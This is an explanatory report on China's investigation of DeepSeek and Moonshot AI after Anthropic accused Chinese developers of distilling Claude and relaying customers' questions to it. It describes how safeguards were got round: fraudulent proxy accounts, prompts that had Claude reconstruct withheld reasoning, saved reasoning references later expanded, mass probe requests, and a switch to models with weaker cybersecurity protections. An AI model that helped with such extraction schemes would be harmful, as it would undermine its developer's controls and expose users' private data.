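# China's 2026 data-security investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI after Anthropic's accusations about Claude

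## What happened, and who is involved?

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, accused seven Chinese AI developers of using Claude without permission to train their own models. It also accused two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of passing their customers' questions to Claude and giving the customers Claude's replies. Anthropic said some of those questions contained military, police and company information. On 22 September The Information reported in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, was investigating both companies over user data that may have reached Anthropic.

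Anthropic bases its accusations on what it says it found in traffic to its own models. The Information reported the investigation, citing unnamed people "with knowledge of the matter". Neither claim is an official finding. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, wrote the same day that her outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the news and that neither company had commented publicly.

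### The companies and the regulator

Anthropic is a San Francisco company whose main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that produce text or computer code in reply to a written request. Amazon is a major backer, and the company presents itself as focused on safety and responsible development, as RTÉ noted in *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Ordinary users type to Claude in a chat window. Software companies tend to use its API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another and can carry millions of them without anyone typing. Anthropic counts this traffic in exchanges, each consisting of one request and its reply. Anthropic has the closest view of the traffic, but it also competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot, so it has a commercial interest in the accusation.

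DeepSeek became famous outside China in January 2025 with its R1 model. According to TechRadar, R1 and the company's earlier V3 rivalled the models behind ChatGPT but cost much less and used much less computing power. Many American commentators called R1's release a Sputnik moment. A year later, Just Security argued that the apparent efficiency that had made DeepSeek's name "did not rest on engineering alone" and pointed to the harvesting of American models' outputs.

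Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded by three former schoolfriends in March 2023, makes the Kimi chatbot and its underlying models. Its investors include Alibaba, itself one of the seven companies Anthropic accused. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone could run it on their own machines. Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), reported that K3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the visible part of websites and apps. But Moonshot itself wrote that K3 still trailed those two models overall, as quoted in CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. DW, in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), put China's lag behind the best American models at a few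 months, down from as much as five years.

The other companies in Anthropic's accusation are Alibaba, Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai), MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both a state regulator and the executive arm of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. It enforces the rules on data exports and can impose fines, revoke licences and order products off the market without first going to court. DeepSeek and Moonshot need its approval to offer their language models to the Chinese public.

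### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher.

Suppose a developer wants a small, cheap model that is good at repairing code. Its staff write 100,000 programming questions. One includes a short function that should return the largest number in a list, and asks why it crashes when the list is empty. The teacher model replies that an empty list has no largest number and supplies a corrected function that checks for the empty case first. The developer stores each question with its answer. Once it has enough pairs, it runs the student model on each question and adjusts the student's weights to make each word of the teacher's answer slightly more probable. After many rounds, the student can also repair functions that weren't in the collection, because techniques such as checking for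 an empty list recur across thousands of the teacher's answers.

The developer needs only the text of the teacher model's replies for this, which anyone with an account can collect.

A reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer, teaches a student model more than a finished answer such as a corrected function, because it includes the steps in between. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning for users, partly to make harvested exchanges less useful to a competitor. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic's first public accusation against DeepSeek and Moonshot, describes one way around this, in which DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning,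 which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts, so Claude's responses can be useful for training even when they contain no answers to imitate.

Nobody in the dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic says that leading AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost customers less. When the White House accused Moonshot in July, its technology adviser Michael Kratsios spoke of the "vital role" of legitimate distillation, according to Axios in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The American security agencies that accused Chinese companies in September also recognised distillation as a useful research method, in an announcement that Intelligence Community News reprinted in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American charges and called the practice widespread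 in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese documents.

Anthropic objects to what it calls "illicit distillation", which means covertly copying a model's abilities on an industrial scale without the owner's permission. A single request is rarely enough to identify it. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-grounded insights with complete reasoning, which any customer might write. Anthropic became suspicious when variants of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

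Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that the February accusation met with scepticism. Commentators pointed to complaints about how Anthropic had collected its own training data, and Lichtenberg noted that the company had settled a suit by authors for $1.5 billion over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

### Why Chinese access to Claude is indirect

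Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Its own terms of service impose the ban on national security grounds, because Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. Chinese companies could for a time get access through subsidiaries abroad. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. For example, a Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing developer may not use Claude.

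A Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers therefore has to go through an intermediary, usually a proxy service that resells access through its own accounts. In China, these services are often called transfer stations. Anthropic says they open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and also use stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. In one case from the February accusation, a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

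Sending requests through a reseller makes the sender harder to identify. The requests do not arrive under DeepSeek's or Moonshot's name, so Anthropic has to infer who is behind them from internet addresses, payment patterns and other technical traces. A question sent from a Chinese chatbot to Claude also passes through the reseller's systems, and Anthropic says that proxy operators often save these exchanges without telling users, and sell them.

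### Whose question is it?

In the coding example, the developer's own staff wrote every question. Sending those questions to Claude through a proxy service breaks Anthropic's terms, and if the developer trains a model on the replies, Anthropic can complain that a competitor has copied its product. These are contract and intellectual property issues, and Anthropic is the injured party. Very little sensitive information leaves China, because the staff can make the questions up.

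Questions from users are different because they can contain private data. A programmer at a Chinese bank might paste part of the bank's payment system into Kimi and ask it to find an error. The code might still contain a database password and a few real customer records left over from testing. If Kimi answers the question itself, this data stays with Moonshot, under terms the programmer accepted. If Moonshot instead relays the question to another company's model, the code, password and customer records go to a reseller and then to an American company. The programmer has no agreement with either of them and may not know they are involved, and the bank's customers are even less likely to know.

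In this example, the export is complete once the question reaches Claude. Even if Moonshot threw the reply away or never trained on it, the bank's data would still have left the country. The injured parties here are the users and the people whose details they typed in. The Chinese state also has an interest where the material is sensitive.

Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot relayed customers' questions to Claude and also collected such exchanges as training material, which reduced their need to come up with questions of their own. Anthropic first made this allegation in September. In February it had described prompts that the companies wrote themselves to draw out particular abilities, which gave a Chinese data regulator little to investigate. The September account said that relaying customers' questions was probably inconsistent with privacy laws and the companies' own terms of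 service.

The reported choice of targets fits this reading. Alibaba ran by far the largest campaign by Anthropic's count, but Stan pointed out that it is not the focus of the investigation. Anthropic does not accuse Alibaba of sending its customers' questions to Claude. The Israeli news site ynet reports in *סערה בסין* (2026) that the Chinese authorities are examining how the information got to Claude and whether DeepSeek and Moonshot broke the country's rules on data transfers.

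Anthropic says that Xiaomi also fed its customers' conversations to Claude, although it replayed saved sessions and did not use Claude's replies to serve the customers. That difference should matter little if the concern is data export. But the military and police examples in Anthropic's account all involve DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Jing Yang, one of the two reporters on The Information's story, wrote that those examples drew the regulator's attention to the two companies.

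### Timeline

- **4 September 2025:** Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers to companies under majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world.
- **23 February 2026:** Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- **16 July 2026:** Moonshot released Kimi K3.
- **22 July 2026:** Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of having distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. He did not explain how the government knew, as CyberScoop noted.
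- **8 September 2026:** The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot among them, of systematic distillation since at least late 2024, as CyberScoop reported in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.
- **10 September 2026:** Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of Claude, with its accusations against seven Chinese developers and the allegation that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relayed customers' questions.
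- **22 September 2026:** The Information reported that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot.

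## What does Anthropic say the two companies did, and where does the figure of 35 million come from?

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some of their customers' questions with Claude's replies, saved the exchanges and used them to train their own models. It makes these accusations in the last chapter of its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. The chapter attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek. These add up to about 35 million, though Anthropic does not give the total.

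### Relaying, saving and training

Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period and showed the replies to customers who believed Kimi had written them. It says DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected customers.

Anthropic is less sure what the customers had been told. It says Moonshot forwarded the requests silently, but also that it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers. It says DeepSeek's customers were "likely" unaware. Anthropic could not determine this from its own traffic, because a request that reaches Claude through a reseller doesn't show what terms the customer accepted.

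Anthropic says that Moonshot relayed exchanges and also kept copies of at least some of them. It accuses DeepSeek of collecting exchanges too. It does not say how many exchanges Moonshot kept or DeepSeek collected.

Anthropic says both companies then trained models on what they had collected, and that both obtained reasoning traces it tries to withhold. It does not name any Kimi or DeepSeek model produced by this training, although it names three models in its case against Alibaba. The accusation about training depends more on inference than the claim that Anthropic received the requests, because training takes place on a company's own computers, where Anthropic cannot observe it.

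A company could do any one of these things without the others. For example, a company with overloaded servers might relay questions to Claude for a week without saving anything. Xiaomi allegedly trained on Claude's responses without showing them to its customers.

Anthropic accuses only two of the seven companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of answering their own customers with Claude's replies. Stan incorrectly wrote that Anthropic had accused all seven of relaying customer requests.

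Anthropic says the campaigns it uncovered targeted Opus, a class of Claude models, and that Moonshot sent Opus the vast majority of those 300,000 relayed requests. It does not repeat the White House's July accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Zhipu is the only company it describes as having tried to distil Fable.

### Adding up the exchanges

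Anthropic counted Moonshot's exchanges from May to July 2026, a period of 92 days. It counted DeepSeek's over 14 days in July. Dividing each count by its number of days gives very different daily averages:

- **Moonshot:** 23 million exchanges over 92 days, or about 250,000 a day.
- **DeepSeek:** 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days, or about 860,000 a day.

DeepSeek's average was therefore about three and a half times Moonshot's, though its total was about half as large. Anthropic does not say which 14 days it counted, or how much traffic DeepSeek sent in the rest of the summer. If DeepSeek was active outside those two weeks, the true total for May to July is higher than 35 million.

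Daily traffic may also have varied widely around these averages. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges to Zhipu over 17 days in June and July, and says more than 3 million of Zhipu's exchanges took place within ten days in June. If those ten days are part of the 17, Zhipu averaged about 300,000 exchanges a day during them and fewer than 60,000 a day in the remaining week. Moonshot's traffic could have been just as uneven, so its busiest fortnight may have been closer to DeepSeek's than the averages suggest.

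### Why 35 million exchanges are not 35 million questions

One person can produce many exchanges, especially with a coding harness, a program such as Claude Code that lets a model read and change the user's code. A programmer might type one instruction to find out why the login page fails. The harness sends it to the model, whose reply names a file it needs, and the harness sends that file in a new request. The model's next reply contains a code change, and the harness runs the tests and sends back the error message. This continues until the page works. If it takes 30 rounds, Anthropic sees 30 exchanges, although the programmer typed only one instruction.

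The 35 million also includes requests that no customer made. Anthropic's figure of 23 million covers all the distillation it attributes to Moonshot, which it says used material "harvested through other means" as well as relayed exchanges. Its only count of relayed requests is the 300,000 for the ten-day period. At Moonshot's average rate, ten days would bring about 2.5 million exchanges, so relayed requests would be around 12% of the traffic. The comparison is rough because Anthropic does not date the ten days and describes them as "one instance" among possibly several, but it gives no reason to assume that most of the 23 million came from customers. Anthropic gives no separate count of relayed requests for DeepSeek.

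Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of relaying conversations through Claude, but it does not say that this was all they did. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters report that ran in The Jerusalem Post, contrasts them too sharply with Alibaba by saying that they appear to have routed live customer conversations through Claude "rather than running bulk queries".

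Anthropic also does not say how many people were affected, or how many of the exchanges contained personal or confidential data. A Chinese regulator would need both numbers to judge how serious the alleged leak was, and it cannot work out either from the 35 million figure.

The total is also a poor measure of how much the companies' models improved. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects response to Anthropic's February accusation, AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes today's distillation as a way of making synthetic data. As with any training data, a developer can discard duplicates and poor answers before training, so it may collect millions of exchanges and use only a fraction of them.

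In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert discusses Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek and others used Claude in reinforcement learning. He calls the numbers of samples "very small", probably enough to give an internal model a start or to run a small experiment. He thinks distillation matters more when a developer trains a model to imitate complete answers with their reasoning, because the model learns ways of reasoning that later training can build on. If he is right, a few hundred thousand well-chosen reasoning traces could help Moonshot more than millions of ordinary replies, a difference that can't be seen in a count of exchanges.

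### The other five companies

Moonshot and DeepSeek account for less than a fifth of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. Stan added up Anthropic's figures for five of the companies and got roughly 190 million exchanges, of which Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths. The table lists Anthropic's counts for 2026, with a daily average for each.

| Company | Exchanges | Period | Average per day | What Anthropic alleges |
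|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million | Collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May–July | 250,000 | Answered customers with Claude's replies and trained on saved exchanges |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Answered customers with Claude's replies and trained on saved exchanges |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Collected Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training |
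| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Replayed its own users' saved sessions to Claude |
| SenseTime | no total | – | – | Bought other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | no total | – | – | Ran a proxy service to harvest exchanges |

Anthropic says that Alibaba generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak of its campaign, and that the material helped to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's staff also allegedly used Claude as a research assistant, for example to build the practice environments in which a model learns by trial and error. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic had to work out which company sent each request. It does not explain how it did this.

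Anthropic says that much of Zhipu's traffic went toward preparing training data. Zhipu had already captured Claude's reasoning and sent it back to Claude to be cleaned up. Anthropic counted 770,609 of these exchanges in ten days. Zhipu also had Claude grade other models' answers and filter training data. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it allegedly tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of leading American models. It started with Fable but gave up because of that model's safeguards. Its employees then switched to an older Opus model and another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker protections.

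The phone maker Xiaomi also develops a family of models called MiMo. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved complete conversations and coding sessions between MiMo and its users, then replayed them to Claude through more than 1,500 accounts. If a user had asked MiMo to repair a program, for example, Xiaomi could later send Claude the same request, have it judge MiMo's attempt, or have it reconstruct the files the user had been working on, to use in training a future model. The user would not have noticed, having received MiMo's answer long before.

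Anthropic says Xiaomi "may have" launched a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to collect sessions from developers abroad. Xiaomi extended the trial and began most of its replaying just as the trial was ending. The timing is consistent with this, but companies also commonly use free trials to attract customers.

The replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi users, in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users had reached MiMo through third-party routing services, which let customers choose among several companies' models and are popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic says it has no indication that Americans' data was exposed. It mentions the hundreds of users in the chapter's introduction, just after naming DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot together, but gives the figure only for Xiaomi in the detailed cases, so the figure does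 not include affected DeepSeek or Moonshot customers.

SenseTime and MiniMax allegedly obtained exchanges that other people had with Claude. Anthropic says SenseTime bought them from data vendors, who had collected them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy service through a shell company, without disclosing the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax created the service to collect exchanges. Anthropic gives no total for either company. The people whose exchanges were collected knew they were using Claude, whereas Kimi customers allegedly did not.

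### Comparison with February

In February, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax. It alleged that all three sought Claude's skill in using software tools, and that Moonshot also sought its ability to analyse data, interpret images and operate a computer. Anthropic said DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents or party leaders. It thought this was probably meant to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

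Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Between the two accusations, DeepSeek's count rose about eightyfold and Moonshot's nearly sevenfold. At its average July rate, DeepSeek would have passed its February count in just over four hours.

These figures are not a reliable measure of growth, though. Anthropic gave no time periods in February, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges cannot be converted into a daily rate to compare with July's. The traffic may also have been of a different kind, because Anthropic's February allegations did not involve customers' requests. A company that relays its customers' coding sessions can produce many exchanges without its staff writing any prompts.

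Anthropic may also have become better at spotting the traffic. It strengthened its detection software earlier this year, and better detection raises the count even if the number of requests stays the same.

Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges with Claude rose sharply between June and September. On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the two leading members of the US Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, it told them that Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. In September, it put the total for May to July at more than 151 million. The two periods overlap by five weeks. Even if all of the earlier exchanges had fallen within those weeks, Alibaba would have had to average about 2.2 million a day from 6 June to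 the end of July to reach the later total. Anthropic does not explain the increase. Traffic may have risen that much, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, or Anthropic may have rechecked its records and found exchanges it had missed in June.

The overall totals are even harder to compare because they cover different sets of companies. MiniMax made up almost four-fifths of the February total and has no September figure, while Alibaba, which is absent from the February figures, makes up about four-fifths of the September total.

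### Anthropic's countermeasures

In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical details of the campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It had also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters exploited most often.

By September, Anthropic had started trying to identify the organisation behind a suspicious group of accounts, so that it could act against the whole group instead of one account at a time. Its detection software looks for requests that seem designed to extract Claude's abilities. When Anthropic is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It can also demand proof of identity from customers who appear to be reselling Claude or using it from China, Russia or Iran.

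Other measures are meant to make Claude's replies less useful for training. Anthropic has Claude summarise its reasoning and, with its Fable 5.1 model, began restricting what new API customers can change in a conversation that already contains such reasoning.

None of this has stopped the campaigns entirely. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Another developer, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would reveal Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

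These measures all concern future requests. Anthropic does not say what it has done with the customer data that DeepSeek and Moonshot had allegedly already sent it.

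## How could a question typed to Kimi or DeepSeek be answered by Claude?

A chatbot app sends the user's text to the company's servers and displays whatever comes back, so the company can use any model to write the reply. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to write some of their replies, reaching it through proxy services.

### The path of a Kimi question

Suppose the bank programmer from the earlier example pastes the payment code into Kimi, and Moonshot relays the question to Claude. Anthropic describes the route only in outline and does not say where the servers are, so the countries given here are mostly inferences from the companies' own policies and from how proxy services usually work.

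1. **The question reaches Moonshot.** Moonshot can read it and keep it as part of the chat history. In Kimi's *Data Usage and Sharing*, a help page, the company says it stores users' data in mainland China and may train models on it after removing whatever could identify a person.
2. **Moonshot sends it to a proxy service.** Moonshot's servers pass the question on instead of giving it to Kimi. The proxy's operator can now read it and save a copy. These services usually run on servers outside China, so the bank's data probably leaves the country at this point, before Anthropic receives anything.
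3. **The proxy service forwards it to Anthropic.** It uses one of its own accounts, so Anthropic sees that account as the customer. Most of the accounts Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The people running them may have been somewhere else, including China.
4. **Claude answers.** Anthropic can read the question and the reply, and it must have stored or inspected some of them, because it describes what they contained. The computers running Claude are probably in the United States. Anthropic said in February that proxy networks also reach Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, as SecurityBrief Asia reported. In that case the cloud company handles the text too.
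5. **The reply comes back as Kimi's.** It returns through the proxy service, whose operator can copy it, and Moonshot displays it in the Kimi window. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. The programmer sees nothing unusual, because the app only ever communicates with Moonshot.

Encryption protects the text between one server and the next, but a proxy service normally decrypts each request before sending it on, so its operator can read the text.

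Claude may receive more than the latest question. A language model has no memory between requests, so the software has to send the earlier messages again each time. DeepSeek tells programmers to include the conversation history with every request in its guide *Using the Anthropic API*. If the bank programmer pasted in the code at nine o'clock and Moonshot relayed only the follow-up question asked at ten, Claude would probably have received the code too, because it would have needed the code to answer.

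Moonshot promises on its help page not to give personal conversations to third parties unless the user consents, the law requires it or a product feature needs it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026) lets outside technical providers process personal information if they follow Moonshot's instructions and use it only for the agreed purpose. Moonshot could argue that a company supplying a model is such a provider, but that would be harder to argue for a reseller that uses fraudulent accounts and may keep what it receives. The policy took effect on 4 August, after the months in which Anthropic counted Moonshot's traffic, so it does not show what customers had agreed to at the time.

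### Almost 300,000 requests in ten days

Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. At the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, accounts averaged more than 800 exchanges a day each.

A light individual user might send six requests a day, so an account with only that much traffic would not have stood out by its volume. But the six-a-day average may be misleading, because Anthropic does not say whether all 5,380 accounts were active for the full ten days, and some may also have carried requests from the reseller's other customers.

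If the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot include the 300,000 requests, those requests make up about 1.3% of the total. The relayed share would then be at least 1.3%, because the 300,000 requests cover only ten days of the three months, and Moonshot may have relayed requests on other days too.

Nobody can work out what share of all Kimi traffic went to Claude from what Anthropic has published. That requires the total number of requests Kimi handled in the same ten days, and Anthropic sees only the requests that reach Claude. Moonshot relayed 1% of Kimi's requests if Kimi handled 3 million a day, but only 0.01% if it handled 300 million. A total from Moonshot for another period would not help much, because demand for Kimi jumped when K3 came out in July and Anthropic has not said when the ten days were.

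The missing share matters for judging Kimi itself. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, points out that someone who rates a relayed answer is partly rating Claude. 林 writes that the extent of Kimi's reliance on Claude depends on how much of the service Moonshot relayed and how much the outside training data improved its models. People who run Kimi's published weights on their own machines avoid the relaying problem, because their questions don't pass through a Moonshot server.

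### How DeepSeek picked out programmers

Anthropic does not say how Moonshot chose which requests to relay, but it says DeepSeek selected users who worked through coding harnesses.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, normally sends requests to Claude. DeepSeek lets programmers use it with DeepSeek's models instead, and publishes setup guides for both Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source alternative. In this setup, a request that names Claude Opus goes to DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, according to the company's documentation, and the customer pays the V4 Pro price. Anthropic alleges the reverse, that programmers who had chosen a DeepSeek model received answers from Opus.

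It says DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified the harness that sent them, tagged the users, and relayed requests from some of them. The search would have been easy, because a harness adds its own standard instructions to what the programmer types. DeepSeek's documentation also shows that the company can tell harnesses apart, since it allows longer replies to certain requests from Claude Code and OpenCode so that those programs work properly. This is an ordinary technical reason to recognise harnesses and is not evidence that DeepSeek relayed any requests.

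The text goes from the programmer's computer to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek (2026) says in its privacy policy that it stores personal data in China and shares it with service providers where they need it for their work. The text then allegedly passes through a proxy service to Claude and back, and could be read and copied at the same points as in Moonshot's case. A Claude Code user's code would therefore leave a program made by Anthropic, go to DeepSeek, and reach Anthropic's model through a reseller.

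A harness can also expose material that the programmer did not knowingly send. Chat users choose what to paste, but a harness opens the files it needs for a task, and any of them may contain passwords or customer records. If the programmer is building an application for other people, the files may contain those people's data too. DeepSeek says its privacy policy does not cover people who use applications that other developers have built on its models. It leaves those developers to inform their users, but they could not have disclosed the relaying if they did not know about it.

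Anthropic does not say how many requests DeepSeek relayed, how many users it selected, how it chose them from those it had tagged, or how many accounts it used. Moonshot's 1.3% cannot substitute for the missing DeepSeek figures, because the two companies may have divided their traffic quite differently.

### The business of reselling Claude

Proxy services existed in China well before these accusations, and most of their customers are not AI developers. Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, explained in *How to Use Banned US Models in China* that China's internet filters block Claude, although the government has not formally banned it, and that American companies restrict access to their models from China. In a study of the resale market published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026, Qian found professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists buying access to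 Claude, sometimes for a tenth of Anthropic's official price.

Different businesses almost always handle different parts of this trade. Some suppliers open or acquire accounts in bulk. The operator of a transfer station buys access to these accounts, runs the server that forwards requests, takes payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and replaces accounts when Anthropic bans them. The customers include individual programmers, companies, makers of other applications and smaller resellers. If Anthropic shuts down one operator, that operator's suppliers and customers can find another.

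Qian writes that the services are technically illegal in China because they offer AI to the public without registering or passing a security assessment. Most small operators go unpunished, though the risk increases as the business grows.

Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House wrongly describe the proxies as something a few Chinese AI companies designed for distillation, when those companies are a small part of a much larger market. Who ran the proxies affects who could have read the relayed questions, but Anthropic does not say who controlled the 5,380 accounts. If Moonshot bought access from an independent reseller, at least one more business handled its customers' text than if Moonshot ran the network itself, as MiniMax allegedly did with its own proxy service.

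Resellers can charge so little partly because they get access cheaply, for example by dividing one flat-rate subscription among several customers. Some also answer with a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Qian cites CISPA, a German research centre for information security, which audited 17 proxy services. In the audit, a model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while Gemini 2.5 bought from Google scored almost 84%.

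Moonshot and DeepSeek would have faced this risk themselves. The 300,000 requests that Anthropic counted did reach Claude, but Anthropic would not have seen any of Moonshot's other requests that a reseller answered with a cheaper model. Moonshot could therefore have sent out more of its customers' questions than Anthropic knows about, and some could have gone to a company that nobody has named. There is no evidence that this happened.

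Resellers can also make money by saving and selling their customers' conversations. Coding sessions are especially valuable because they contain real problems, the surrounding code and often a record of which solution worked. According to Qian, several Chinese developers have said that resellers offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and make their profit from the saved conversations. She adds that nobody has verified how systematically resellers collect and sell these records, or who buys them. Her study relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, according to a summary of it, *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*.

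Qian found collections of Claude's reasoning, of unclear origin, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They show that such material circulates, but not that resellers supplied it. Anthropic says more firmly that operators sell what they save. If the reseller between Moonshot and Claude sold what it saved, another AI developer could have bought the bank's code as training data. Anthropic does not claim that any relayed question was sold this way.

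China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, has warned the public about these resellers. The ministry cited weak encryption, swapped models and operators that may keep users' data, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. If Anthropic is right, someone who followed that advice and used Kimi instead could still have had their questions sent through a reseller.

### Why a company might relay its customers' questions

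Anthropic says both companies wanted the exchanges for training. They could have trained on Claude's replies without showing them to customers, and Anthropic does not explain why they showed them. Any account of their motives is therefore partly inference.

DeepSeek and Moonshot may have wanted to give better answers. Claude is popular with Chinese programmers, and WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes engineers at several Chinese tech companies who preferred it to domestic models for writing code. DeepSeek allegedly chose coding users, which would fit this motive. Moonshot had less to gain once it had K3, which ranked above the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8 in a broad comparison of text answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But the ten days of relaying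 may have come before K3's release, when Moonshot still offered an older model.

Training could also explain why the companies relayed questions live. In a live coding session, the harness tests Claude's changes on the programmer's computer and returns the real results. A company that saves the session gets a complete record of Claude working on a real problem, including what failed. Live relaying avoids the reconstruction that Xiaomi's replayed sessions allegedly needed. Anthropic does not say that the companies relayed questions live for this reason.

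Claude does not send its full reasoning with an answer, but it sends a coded reference that lets Anthropic's system retrieve the reasoning if the conversation continues. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references with the replies and later got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning traces. One customer's question could therefore lead to further requests to Claude that no customer had made.

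A shortage of computing power is another possible motive. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on 19 July because requests over the previous 48 hours had come close to the limits of its computing clusters. American export controls add to the shortage by restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Chinese AI labs talk about their limited computing power "all the time".

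DeepSeek was also under pressure. It introduced higher peak-hour prices in mid-July, while demand for computing power was outpacing supply, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. In a shortage, it would make sense to hand over coding sessions to Claude, because a single task can require dozens of long requests.

Cost seems to count against this explanation. Anthropic charges many times more than DeepSeek for the same amount of text (The Next Web, 2026), so a company relaying questions to Claude at Anthropic's official prices would probably lose money. The loss would shrink or disappear at a tenth of those prices, but nobody has reported what Moonshot or DeepSeek paid.

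The timing of the requests could help separate these motives. If the companies were short of computing power, relaying should have risen when their own servers were busiest and fallen at night. If they mainly wanted training data, they had less reason to relay more at busy times. Anthropic can see when each request reached Claude, but it has not published the times.

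## What military, police and company information is said to have reached Claude?

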